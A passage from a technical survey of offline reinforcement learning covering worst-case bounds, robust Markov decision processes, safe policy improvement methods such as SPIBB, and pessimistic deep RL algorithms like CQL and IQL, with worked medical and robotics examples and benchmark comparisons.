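The result about returns is weak evidence because the task is so simple. The reward depends only on the state before the action, so only the first action affects the two-step return. That return is about 2.94 if the first action is 0.1 and 2.31 if it is 0. A higher average return means only that the Lagrangian bound led to the better of these two actions more often.

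Tightening the bounds cannot help on the smallest grid, which has one record of each action, at the corner (1, 1). With so little data, all the bounds already equal the exact worst case. The formulas give a guarantee of 2.31 if the first action is 0, which is exactly its true return, and 1.68 if it is 0.1, so even the exact rule picks 0, the worse action. The guarantee for 0.1 is lower because its single record does not determine where the system would go from the actual starting point, and one of the possibilities is bad.

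### More than two steps

The 2012 paper left the case of longer plans open. The same group's full version, *Min max generalization for deterministic batch mode reinforcement learning* (Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues, 2013), extends both relaxations to any fixed number of steps. The order of the bounds stays the same.

In a longer plan, the uncertainty about one state determines the size of the ball around the next. The trust-region method keeps one record l_t per step, and the greatest possible distance between the system and that record grows according to

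$$D_0 = \|x_0 - x^{l_0}\|, \qquad D_t = \|y^{l_{t-1}} - x^{l_t}\| + L_f D_{t-1}.$$

The reward at each step after the first is at least r^{l_t} − L_ρD_t. Summing these bounds penalises every later jump exactly as CGRL does. The trust-region bound therefore improves on CGRL only through the first reward, however long the plan is. In the puddle world, the guarantee of −1.2 million would have stayed practically unchanged. But the bound takes little computation, because CGRL's backward pass can compute it with a change to only the first step.

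The Lagrangian relaxation can improve every step, because it combines all the records and keeps the constraints that link repeated actions. Fonteneau and colleagues note that, for long plans, it is equivalent to semidefinite relaxation, a standard tool for problems with quadratic constraints. Solving it takes polynomial time for one sequence of actions, but they find the best sequence by trying them all. Two steps with four treatments make 16 sequences, while the 25 steps of the puddle world, with four directions each, make about 10¹⁵. The tighter bound is therefore practical only for short plans or for checking a few candidates proposed by another method.

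Other researchers seem to have taken little notice. The University of Liège's online repository shows two Scopus citations for the journal article, both self-citations. In a talk entitled *Min Max Generalization for Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2013) listed problems they had not solved, including infinite horizons, an exact solution, random systems, and policies in place of fixed action sequences. A policy that reacts to the state it reaches can have a better worst case than any fixed sequence, because it can choose its second action after seeing where the first one led. For random systems, researchers usually take the worst case over transition probabilities instead of over Lipschitz functions.

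## Guarantees when outcomes are random

CGRL's guarantee holds only in deterministic systems. If outcomes are random, the data show only how often each outcome occurred. Researchers therefore let the transition probabilities vary within a set consistent with the data and plan for the worst case in that set. They call this model a robust Markov decision process, after the Markov decision process, the standard model of a random system with states, actions and rewards. Unlike CGRL's solution, its solution is a policy that chooses each action based on the current state.

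### The worst plausible probabilities

The idea dates from at least 1973, when Satia and Lave studied it. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, later gave it a full theory and fast algorithms. For every state x and action u, the analyst specifies a set 𝒫(x, u) of plausible probability distributions over the next state y. The best worst-case return V(x) then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

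$$V(x) = \max_u \; \min_{p\in\mathcal P(x,u)} \; \sum_y p(y)\big[r(x,u,y)+\gamma V(y)\big].$$

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary equation that fitted Q iteration solves approximately. The minimum stands for an imaginary opponent who sees the chosen action and picks the worst distribution in the set. A program can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that for suitable sets the minimum adds very little computing time.

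The size of the set depends on the number of records. If the file contains N records of action u in state x, with observed frequencies p̂, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use the set

$$\sum_y |p(y)-\hat p(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}},$$

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities lie within these limits for every state and action at once.

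In the following constructed example, a doctor makes one decision, between drugs A and B. Recovery gives a return of 100 and anything else gives 0. With two drugs and two outcomes, the inequality behind the formula above puts each true recovery rate within √(ln(4/δ)/(2N)) of the observed rate, which is 1.48/√N for 95% confidence. The file has 400 records of drug A with 280 recoveries, so A's worst-case return is 70 − 7.4 = 62.6. Drug B has an observed recovery rate of 80%, but its worst case depends on how many records there are:

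| Records of B | Recoveries | Plausible recovery rate | Worst-case return | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 33% to 100% | 33.2 | A |
| 40 | 32 | 57% to 100% | 56.6 | A |
| 100 | 80 | 65% to 95% | 65.2 | B |
| 1,000 | 800 | 75% to 85% | 75.3 | B |

An analyst who trusted the observed rates would choose B after ten records, while one who followed the robust plan would wait for about 73. Quadrupling the number of records halves the margin, so most of the reduction comes from the first few dozen.

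The choice of distance between distributions also matters, especially for unrecorded outcomes. Iyengar uses the relative entropy D(p‖p̂) = Σ p ln(p/p̂), which is infinite whenever p gives some probability to an outcome with an observed frequency of zero. A complication missing from 20 records therefore counts as impossible. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood region is a better choice for a cautious method because it reverses the two distributions and measures D(p̂‖p), which stays finite. With the usual large-sample threshold for 95% confidence, it would allow the missing complication a probability of up to about 9%.

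### Why the sets must be independent

The robust Bellman equation takes the minimum separately for each state and action. This requires rectangularity, the assumption that the opponent's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for any other. Without it, finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard.

Rectangularity is often unrealistic. For example, the risks of several drugs in several states will all be higher if a patient's kidneys clear drugs slowly and lower if they clear them quickly. A rectangular set does not capture such links. It also contains environments in which every estimate is wrong in the worst direction at the same time, even if the data make that combination extremely unlikely.

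The assumption also lets the opponent change the probabilities every time the system returns to the same state, although a real patient's probabilities may be fixed but unknown. This matters less, because Iyengar proves that if a policy always applies the same rule in the same state, the worst fixed probabilities are just as bad for it as the worst changing ones. A policy that learned from the patient's responses during treatment could do better against fixed probabilities, but solving the robust equation does not produce such a policy.

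### Percentiles instead of worst cases

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study a less extreme criterion. It starts from a probability distribution over possible systems, which an analyst can compute by combining the data with a prior belief. Percentile optimisation then looks for the policy h and the highest number y such that

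$$\Pr\big[J_p(h) \ge y \mid \text{data}\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta,$$

where J_p(h) is the return of h if the transition probabilities are p. With δ = 0.05, the policy must reach y in 95% of the plausible systems, weighted by their probability. With δ = 0.5, the criterion becomes the median return.

The percentile applies to the return as a whole, so independent errors can partly cancel. Suppose a plan passes through ten states, and the estimate of the expected reward in each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% guarantee on the total is then about 5.2 (1.645 × √10) below the estimate. A rectangular set that covers all ten rewards with 95% confidence must allow for each estimate being about 2.58 too high. In the worst case, all ten are too high by that much, so the guarantee is about 25.8 below the estimate.

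Percentile optimisation is hard to compute. Delage and Mannor found efficient solutions for some forms of uncertainty, but other forms are intractable. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the robust equation as an approximation. If a set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, a policy's worst case over that set is a valid 95% guarantee, though often a low one.

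They improve this guarantee by changing the shape of the set. Uncertainty about which of two next states will follow does no harm if both are equally good, so the set can be wide in that direction. Their algorithm makes the set narrowest for the next states whose values lie furthest from the middle, then enlarges the whole set until it has the required confidence again. They report much better guarantees than earlier sets of the same kind.

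### Testing a new policy before adopting it

A hospital with a reasonable treatment policy may only need to know that a new one is no worse. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a minimum return and an error probability δ. Their algorithm has a probability of at most δ of choosing a policy whose return is below that minimum. If the minimum is the current policy's return, this is safe policy improvement.

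The algorithm splits the recorded histories into two parts. It uses the training part to search for a promising policy, and the test part to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's return. If the bound reaches the user's minimum, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution, and the hospital keeps its current policy. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same researchers, describes the importance sampling method used to compute the bound.

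The split is necessary because a search tends to select policies whose estimated performance is too high by luck. Suppose 20 candidate policies all fall just short of the minimum, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the algorithm tested all of them and kept any that passed, it would accept a bad policy 64% of the time. With the split, the algorithm tests only one candidate on the test data, so the chance of accepting a bad policy stays at 5%.

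The guarantee weakens when the procedure is repeated. If each round has at most a probability δ of accepting a bad policy, the 2015 paper stated that the probability over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing, although Thomas notes that the true risk may be lower.

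The test needs no model of the system and no assumption about how states resemble one another. Its weakness is that importance sampling has high variance over long horizons. In the earlier HIV example, where only about one history in a million matched the new policy, a policy would almost never pass a test on a few thousand patients, however good it was.

### Comparing two policies in the same world

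The approach of Thomas and colleagues also accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. Petrik and colleagues point out that a new policy could instead depart from the baseline only in the states where the data are good. They choose the policy that maximises

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[J_p(h)-J_p(b)\big],$$

where b is the baseline. They call this minimising robust baseline regret. The criterion belongs to robust planning, because it takes the worst case over a set of plausible systems, but what it guarantees is an improvement over current practice. The baseline itself scores zero, so the best policy can't score below zero, and it is safe whenever the set contains the true system.

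The difference from an ordinary robust plan is easiest to see in an example from the paper. A new policy takes a better action than the baseline in a state where the data are precise, which adds 1 to the return. In a later state, where the outcome is very uncertain, both policies do the same thing:

| | Later state turns out well | Later state turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
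| New policy | 11 | −9 |

The new policy is better by 1 in both cases. A standard robust test rejects it because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10. The baseline would fail the same test against itself. Petrik and colleagues' criterion compares the two policies under the same probabilities, so the uncertainty they share cancels out.

The policy with the best guarantee may have to choose actions at random. In another of the paper's examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 in one plausible system and by 0 in another, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees an average improvement of 0.5.

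Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even with rectangular sets and a fixed new policy. The opponent tries to lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's, but must choose one distribution for both. If both policies take the same action in some state, the worst choice depends on how often each policy reaches that state and what it does afterwards, so the state-by-state minimum of the robust Bellman equation no longer works. The proof shows that the opponent's problem can encode Boolean satisfiability, a standard hard problem in logic.

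Their practical algorithm assumes that the data describe the baseline's own actions perfectly. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and ordinary robust planning can solve the rest of the problem. In a test on trading energy with a battery, this algorithm gave the largest improvement in most cases, though the researchers averaged only five runs. Outside knowledge also shrank the uncertainty set in this test. Because the physics of the battery is well understood, only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain, rather than the outcomes of about 1,000 pairs of states and actions.

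The assumption of perfect data fails badly for some baselines. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) that if the baseline sometimes tries every action in every state, the algorithm plans as if the observed frequencies were exact everywhere.

### Copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB, replaces the search over plausible systems with a counting rule. The analyst chooses a threshold, and an action is rare in a state if the file contains fewer records of that state-action pair than the threshold. For every rare action, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of choosing it. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those with enough records.

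Here is one state with invented counts and a threshold of 10. The last column shows a variant in which the baseline's probability for a rare action is only an upper limit:

| Treatment | Records | Baseline | Estimated return | Greedy policy | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both drugs | 62 | 60% | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First drug only | 26 | 25% | 58 | 0% | 85% | 90% |
| Second drug only | 8 | 10% | 90 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
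| Neither drug | 4 | 5% | 20 | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The greedy policy always gives the second drug alone, based on eight records. SPIBB keeps the probability of that choice at 10% and moves the 60% probability of giving both drugs to giving only the first. Its estimated advantage over the baseline is 0.60 × (58 − 50) = 4.8. The two doubtful estimates, 90 and 20, cancel because SPIBB and the baseline use those treatments equally often. The same cancellation occurs in Petrik and colleagues' example, and it takes only simple arithmetic. Over many steps, the cancellation is less complete because the new policy may reach a state with rare actions more often than the baseline did.

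The variant also drops the treatment with neither drug, because its estimated outcome is poor. That estimate comes from four records, but the variant uses it only to avoid an action. Laroche and colleagues can't prove that the variant is safe, yet it was usually safer than SPIBB in their experiments.

SPIBB also works inside fitted Q iteration. If R(y) is the set of rare actions in state y, and b(u|y) is the baseline's probability of taking action u there, the target becomes

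$$o^l = r^l + \gamma\!\!\sum_{u\in R(y^l)}\! b(u|y^l)\,\hat Q(y^l,u) \;+\; \gamma\Big(\sum_{u\notin R(y^l)}\! b(u|y^l)\Big)\max_{u\notin R(y^l)}\hat Q(y^l,u).$$

The maximum now covers only well-recorded actions. An overestimated rare action can still enter the target, but only with the weight the baseline gives it.

### How the methods compare

Laroche and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid of 25 cells with four moves. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They ran every algorithm on 100,000 randomly generated datasets and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%, which reveals rare but severe failures.

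Ordinary planning from the observed frequencies beat the baseline on average but produced catastrophic policies fairly often, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two records of them, and a single lucky outcome can distort the whole plan. SPIBB's variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs. SPIBB itself did slightly worse, and fell below the baseline only with low thresholds on datasets of ten trajectories. The method of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe but improved less on the baseline.

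The robust Markov decision process did worse than ordinary planning. Its policies kept the robot in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of sending it to the goal. Petrik and colleagues' formula suggests why. For 25 states, four actions and 90% confidence, it gives any action with 12 records or fewer a limit above 2, the largest distance possible between two distributions. The opponent can then choose any outcome, including one that keeps the robot from the goal forever. If every route to the goal has a worst-case return of zero, heading there does not improve a robust plan's worst-case return.

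A simpler method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions, matched the SPIBB variant on average when the penalty weight was 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary planning, and at 0.004 the agent ignored the goal. Even at 0.003, the best setting, some runs on small datasets were catastrophic.

SPIBB's caution is more useful when the baseline is good. On randomly generated systems with 50 states, ordinary planning was better and safer than SPIBB when the baseline was poor and the dataset small, since almost any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to optimal, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Hospital baselines are presumably closer to the second case.

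Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Since continuous states almost never repeat, they replaced counts with pseudo-counts, in which each record of the same action adds between 0 and 1 depending on how close its state is to the current one. An ordinary network trained on 10,000 to 30,000 transitions did much worse than the baseline. With SPIBB, the average return improved at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the worst 10% of runs improved from a threshold of 8. But pseudo-counts rely on nearby states behaving alike, and someone has to choose how close states must be to count as nearby.

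### Millions of records, or ten

The thresholds in these experiments mostly lay between 5 and 20. The theory asks for far more. Laroche and colleagues derive from Petrik and colleagues' work that planning from observed frequencies costs at most ζ relative to the baseline, with probability 1 − δ, if every pair of state and action has at least

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}$$

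records, where V_max is the largest possible return. For the 25-cell grid, γ was 0.95 and V_max is 1. To limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 8.2 million records of each of the 100 pairs. SPIBB's theorem removes the requirement that every pair reach the threshold, but its guarantee still depends on a threshold of this order. At a threshold of 10, it permits a loss of more than 100 in a problem where no return exceeds 1.

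So the theorem doesn't explain the good results, which come from experiments on small simulated problems. The researchers could see that a threshold was safe because they had thousands of datasets and the true system to test on, whereas a hospital has only one dataset.

Part of the gap comes from the term 2^|X|, which allows for any action leading to any state. Behzadian and colleagues let the analyst rule out impossible transitions in advance. If each action can lead to only four known states, 2⁴ can replace 2^|X|. In a problem with 1,000 states and four actions, this cuts the required number of records by a factor of almost 50. The small grid still needs about 3.5 million records per pair, mainly because of the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 here. That factor covers the case where the policy meets the worst estimation error at every step and the errors add up.

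Other researchers have changed the rule instead of the proof, by replacing the fixed threshold. A threshold of ten records treats an action with nine records completely differently from one with ten, but makes no distinction between ten records and a thousand. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead limit how far the policy may move from the baseline according to the uncertainty of each estimate, so it can shift a little probability towards an action whose value is uncertain. They prove that this is still safe and report significantly better results than earlier methods. Papers such as *More for Less* (2023) and *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) continue the search for guarantees that need less data.

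Even a threshold of 10 is high for clinical data. The HIV file has 6,000 transitions, so at most 600 of the four million cell-drug combinations could have ten records each, and SPIBB would copy the behaviour policy almost everywhere.

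## Caution in large problems

SPIBB copies the baseline wherever an action has too few records. If the state is a camera image or a vector of several hundred measurements, almost every state occurs only once, so SPIBB copies the baseline almost everywhere. Lipschitz bounds don't help either, because the distance between two images has little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose an image has 100 by 100 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. Raising every pixel by 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 5, while replacing a white obstacle of 4 by 4 pixels with black background moves it a distance of 4. If hitting the obstacle lowers the reward by 100, the Lipschitz constant of the reward must be at least 25. A method that uses this constant would then subtract 125 from an estimate for a slight change in brightness.

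Researchers instead let a neural network learn which states are similar, so they can no longer be certain about cases that fall between the recorded ones. The training procedure then has to provide the caution. The theory behind this approach starts with a penalty for uncertainty.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an algorithm that works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state by regression, then subtracts an uncertainty term Γ:

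$$\hat Q_t(x,u) = \hat{\mathbb E}\big[r+\hat V_{t+1}(y)\,\big|\,x,u\big]-\Gamma_t(x,u), \qquad \hat V_t(x)=\max_u \hat Q_t(x,u).$$

The term is valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regression's error is at most Γ for every state, action and step at once. In that case, the return of the computed policy ĥ falls short of the return of the best policy h* by at most

$$J^{h^*}-J^{\hat h} \;\le\; 2\sum_{t}\mathbb E_{h^*}\big[\Gamma_t(x_t,u_t)\big].$$

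The right-hand side averages uncertainty along the path of the best policy, so uncertainty elsewhere does not affect the bound. The case of a single decision shows why. Let u* be the best action and û the action with the highest lower estimate. The true value of û is at least its lower estimate, which is at least the lower estimate of u*. That estimate is at most 2Γ(u*) below the true value of u*, so û is at most 2Γ(u*) worse than u*, regardless of the size of Γ(û).

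Suppose a file has 400 records of a drug with an average benefit of 1, and one record for each of 99 useless drugs. Each result includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 99 single results averages about 2.5, so a greedy policy will almost certainly choose a useless drug. Jin and colleagues call the link between the policy and the errors a spurious correlation, because both come from the same data. For 95% confidence in all the estimates at once, Γ is 3.48/√N, which is 0.17 for the good drug and 3.48 for each of the others. If the confidence limits hold, the lower estimate is at least 0.65 for the good drug and at most zero for each useless one. The bound on the loss is 0.35, and a thousand more useless drugs would raise it only to about 0.41.

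This is why the data only needs to cover one good policy. A pessimistic method doesn't need records of bad actions, since it gives low estimates to actions without records.

The theorem leaves open where Γ comes from. Jin and colleagues give a formula for systems in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features φ(x, u):

$$\Gamma(x,u)=\beta\sqrt{\varphi(x,u)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi(x,u)}, \qquad \Lambda = I+\sum_l \varphi(x^l,u^l)\,\varphi(x^l,u^l)^\top.$$

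If each pair of state and action has its own feature, the uncertainty penalty is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that pair. With shared features, a record also reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs. If K recorded runs cover the best policy's features well, the gap in expected return between the best policy and the computed one shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. No algorithm can improve on this one by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

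The theorem assumes linear dynamics. This is a much stronger assumption than linear values alone, which Wang and colleagues assumed when they proved that the required number of samples can grow exponentially. The theorem also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that matters, which is often untrue of clinical records.

The general bound would also hold for a neural network given a valid Γ, but the linear formula doesn't provide one. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that methods based on estimated uncertainty had generally performed poorly offline because the estimates have to be very accurate. The most widely used methods therefore don't compute Γ.

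### Staying near the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues followed their experiments on extrapolation error with an algorithm called batch-constrained deep Q-learning, or BCQ. It limits the maximum in the target to a set C(y) of candidate actions that resemble those in the data:

$$o^l=r^l+\gamma\max_{u\in C(y^l)}\hat Q(y^l,u).$$

BCQ needs a model of the behaviour policy to propose candidate actions. Kumar and colleagues see this as a weakness of many such methods, because the behaviour policy can be hard to estimate, especially if the data come from several sources. If the model proposes an action absent from the data, taking the maximum over the candidates' estimated values can reintroduce extrapolation error.

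TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, needs no such model. It adds an imitation term to the objective of an ordinary algorithm. In its simplest form, such an objective is

$$\max_h\;\mathbb E_{(x,u)}\Big[\lambda\,\hat Q(x,h(x))-\|h(x)-u\|^2\Big],$$

where the average runs over the recorded states and actions. With λ = 0 the policy copies the data, and with a very large λ it is greedy. Suppose the action is a dose, and near the recorded dose the Q-function rises by g per unit. The policy then exceeds the recorded dose by λg/2. If the slope is an artefact of the regression, with λ = 1 and g = 4, patients get two units too much. The imitation term limits the damage from a wrong slope, but it can't detect that the slope is wrong.

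Squared distance has another drawback when the data contain two different good choices. If half the doctors gave 0 units and half gave 10, the imitation term pulls the policy towards 5, a dose nobody tried. A candidate set that contains only doses near 0 and 10 would avoid this. Both approaches limit the policy if the recorded actions were poor.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy free and changes the Q-function instead. Kumar and colleagues train it to minimise

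$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\sum_u e^{Q(x,u)}-\mathbb E_{u\sim b}\,Q(x,u)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(Q(x,u)-o)^2\big].$$

The last term is the usual regression on the targets o. The logarithm approximates the highest value of any action in the state, so minimising it lowers the values of whichever actions look best. The term with the behaviour policy b raises the values of recorded actions again, but an unrecorded action with a high value is only lowered.

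A simpler version, which Kumar and colleagues analyse in detail, has an exact solution when a table stores a separate value for every state and action. For a policy h, each round sets

$$Q(x,u)=o(x,u)-\alpha\left(\frac{h(u|x)}{b(u|x)}-1\right).$$

For a single decision, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the doctors' probability of choosing each treatment by 1 + (Q(u) − Q̄)/(2α), where Q(u) is the treatment's estimated return before the penalty and Q̄ is the average estimate under the doctors' policy. In the SPIBB example, the estimates for the four treatments were 50, 58, 90 and 20, and the doctors chose them 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the time. With α = 20, the new probabilities are about 53%, 27%, 19% and 1%, so the doubtful second drug rises from 10% to 19%.

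The formula includes each treatment's share but not the number of records, so the second drug would get the same 19% with 8,000 records as with 8. The amount of data enters only through α. The theory requires a smaller α as records accumulate, but the analyst has to choose its value.

The lower bound applies to the policy's average value in a state, so individual actions can still be overestimated. In the example, the policy gives both drugs less often than the doctors did, so the formula raises that treatment's value from 50 to about 52. A CQL value may therefore mislead anyone who reads it as a safe estimate for a single treatment.

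For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has some records in every recorded state. Kumar and colleagues extend the bound to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a network as nearly linear during training, so the result doesn't cover every network used in practice. They also prove a safe policy improvement bound that, like the one for SPIBB, grows with the square of the horizon.

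In the original experiments, CQL did best when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. On a mixture of random and expert data from the hopping robot, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while no earlier method exceeded 11.1. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found on two similar robots that CQL's score fell as the proportion of random data rose. This may be because good actions then make up a smaller share of the records, so choosing them consistently incurs a larger penalty.

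### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over actions with a separate function V(x), which they train on recorded pairs only. It minimises an asymmetric squared error:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,u)}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb 1(d<0)|\,d^2\,\big], \qquad d=\hat Q(x,u)-V(x).$$

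With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to actions with values above V, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. Statisticians call V an expectile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data. For the four treatments above, V is 54.5 with τ = 0.5, 58.7 with 0.7, 70.3 with 0.9, and close to 90 as τ approaches 1.

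The Q-function then learns by ordinary regression on the target r + γV(y). It is kept separate from V because a single function that learned an upper expectile of these targets would also favour lucky outcomes, since a bad action that happens to turn out well can produce a high target. The ordinary regression averages over this luck before V is used to compare actions.

The last step computes a policy by imitation, weighting each recorded action by exp(β(Q̂ − V)), so the policy mostly copies actions whose Q̂ exceeds V. In the two-state example, the file contains only the correct action for s₁, so IQL with a separate value for each state copies that action and solves the problem, which fitted Q iteration failed to do.

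Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best recorded action, assuming the functions fit perfectly and there is no sampling error. Neither assumption holds for a neural network trained on a limited dataset. With images, each state usually has one recorded action, so the "best recorded action" comes from other states that the network treats as similar. Rare actions are also still a problem. The 90 in the example comes from eight records, and the objective doesn't discount it for that, so a high τ can spread an estimate that is too high by chance through the Q-function.

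IQL's performance also depends on implementation details. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five changes that each lowered its total return by 14 to 17%, including using a high τ and not rescaling rewards.

### How the methods compare

Kostrikov and colleagues compared the methods on D4RL, a standard set of simulated tasks and recorded data. These are the total scores on nine tasks in which a robot runs, hops or walks, and on six in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze:

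| Method | Nine movement tasks | Six mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all the data | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| Copying the best 10% of runs | 666.2 | 134.2 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

On the movement tasks, copying the best tenth of the runs did almost as well as any form of reinforcement learning. The larger mazes have few or no good complete runs to copy, so a method has to join parts of different runs, as artificial trajectories do. CQL and IQL did far better than the other methods on these mazes.

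The ranking has not held up on other data. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets, with up to 200 settings for each combination, and found that no method was best everywhere. On tasks with continuous actions, ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, did best overall. On Atari games, imitating the better runs again did best.

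Each cautious method was strong on some kinds of data and weak on others. BCQ led on one family of mazes and on data from scripted controllers but did badly on Atari. IQL was strongest on data from agents trained by reinforcement learning. ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC, was competitive on data that came partly from planning programs. CQL was last overall on continuous actions but third on Atari. Omi and colleagues also ran CQL's original code and got similar results, so a programming error is unlikely to explain its poor performance.

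On the seven datasets recorded by people, imitation methods ranked highest, and IQL and ReBRAC were much less competitive. All seven involve simulated robots, but hospital records also come from people, so an analyst with such records should at least compare any new policy with a good imitation of the old one. Results from other data do not reliably show which method will perform best. When Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by source and ranked the algorithms within each group, the rankings agreed less than they did when datasets were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes.

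The choice of summary statistic also affects how safe a method appears. In this study, a score of 1 is the average return of the recorded runs, and a score of 0 is the return of random actions. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so it can leave out severe failures. The other statistic averages how far scores fall below 1 and ignores any amount above 1, which is closer to what safe policy improvement requires. On one group of robot tasks, IQL had the best interquartile mean, while ACT had the smallest average shortfall.

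### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A high score doesn't prove that a method has made good use of the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in benchmark data with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents, some on the altered data and others on the true rewards.

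The most striking results came from the hopping robot, which has to move forward without falling. In one dataset, the robot fell after 457 steps on average. ATAC, a provably pessimistic method, kept it upright for 808 steps when trained with the true rewards, and for nearly the full 1,000 when trained with zero or negated rewards. In a dataset of random actions, the robot fell after 22 steps on average. ATAC trained on that data reached 79 steps with the true rewards and 959 with negated ones.

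Li and colleagues explain this by showing that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a different problem, that of maximising the rewards in the dataset without ever leaving the data. Before training on wrong rewards, they had deleted the transitions in which the robot fell. A fall therefore took the robot outside the data, so it could stay within the data for long only by staying upright. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the rewards used in training hardly affect how well the learned policy performs.

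An agent that chooses a recorded action at every step can still end up in situations the data doesn't cover. For example, if a supervisor stopped some of the recorded runs just before an accident, the data includes every action up to that point but not what would have followed. Simple imitation can repeat those actions and go beyond the data. A pessimistic Q-function penalises the unrecorded outcomes, which also lowers its value estimates for the earlier actions that lead to them.

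The effect depends on the data. Another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, can't end a run by falling, so all its runs last 1,000 steps and staying within the data takes no skill. Training it with wrong rewards mostly produced policies no better than imitation. On data from many varied policies, agents with wrong rewards also generally did worse than agents with the true ones, because only some of the many ways to stay within the data were good. Broader data can therefore be a disadvantage if the rewards are unreliable.

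Two details make the results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues chose up to two settings per algorithm by testing the policies in the simulator and scoring them with the true reward, so their choices used some information about the real task. Deleting the falls also affected the algorithms differently. On one walking dataset, CQL with zero rewards kept the robot up for only 105 steps, against 840 in the data. With the true rewards and the falls deleted, CQL still kept it up for only 130 steps, so the wrong rewards were probably not the main cause of the early falls.

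Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will rarely leave them even if its rewards are wrong. In medicine, such an algorithm wouldn't need examples of harmed patients to learn what to avoid. But if a hospital's records include patients who deteriorated after a certain treatment, only the reward can steer the policy away from deterioration, because deterioration is then part of the data.

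The same mechanism preserves harm when recorded practice is bad. Suppose doctors have always given one group of patients too little pain relief. An analyst could change the reward to count these patients' pain properly, but the data would still contain no adequate doses for them, so a pessimistic policy would go on undertreating them. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the rewards does not easily correct social biases in the data. More caution makes the problem worse, because it keeps the policy closer to what the doctors did.

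### Separate limits on harm

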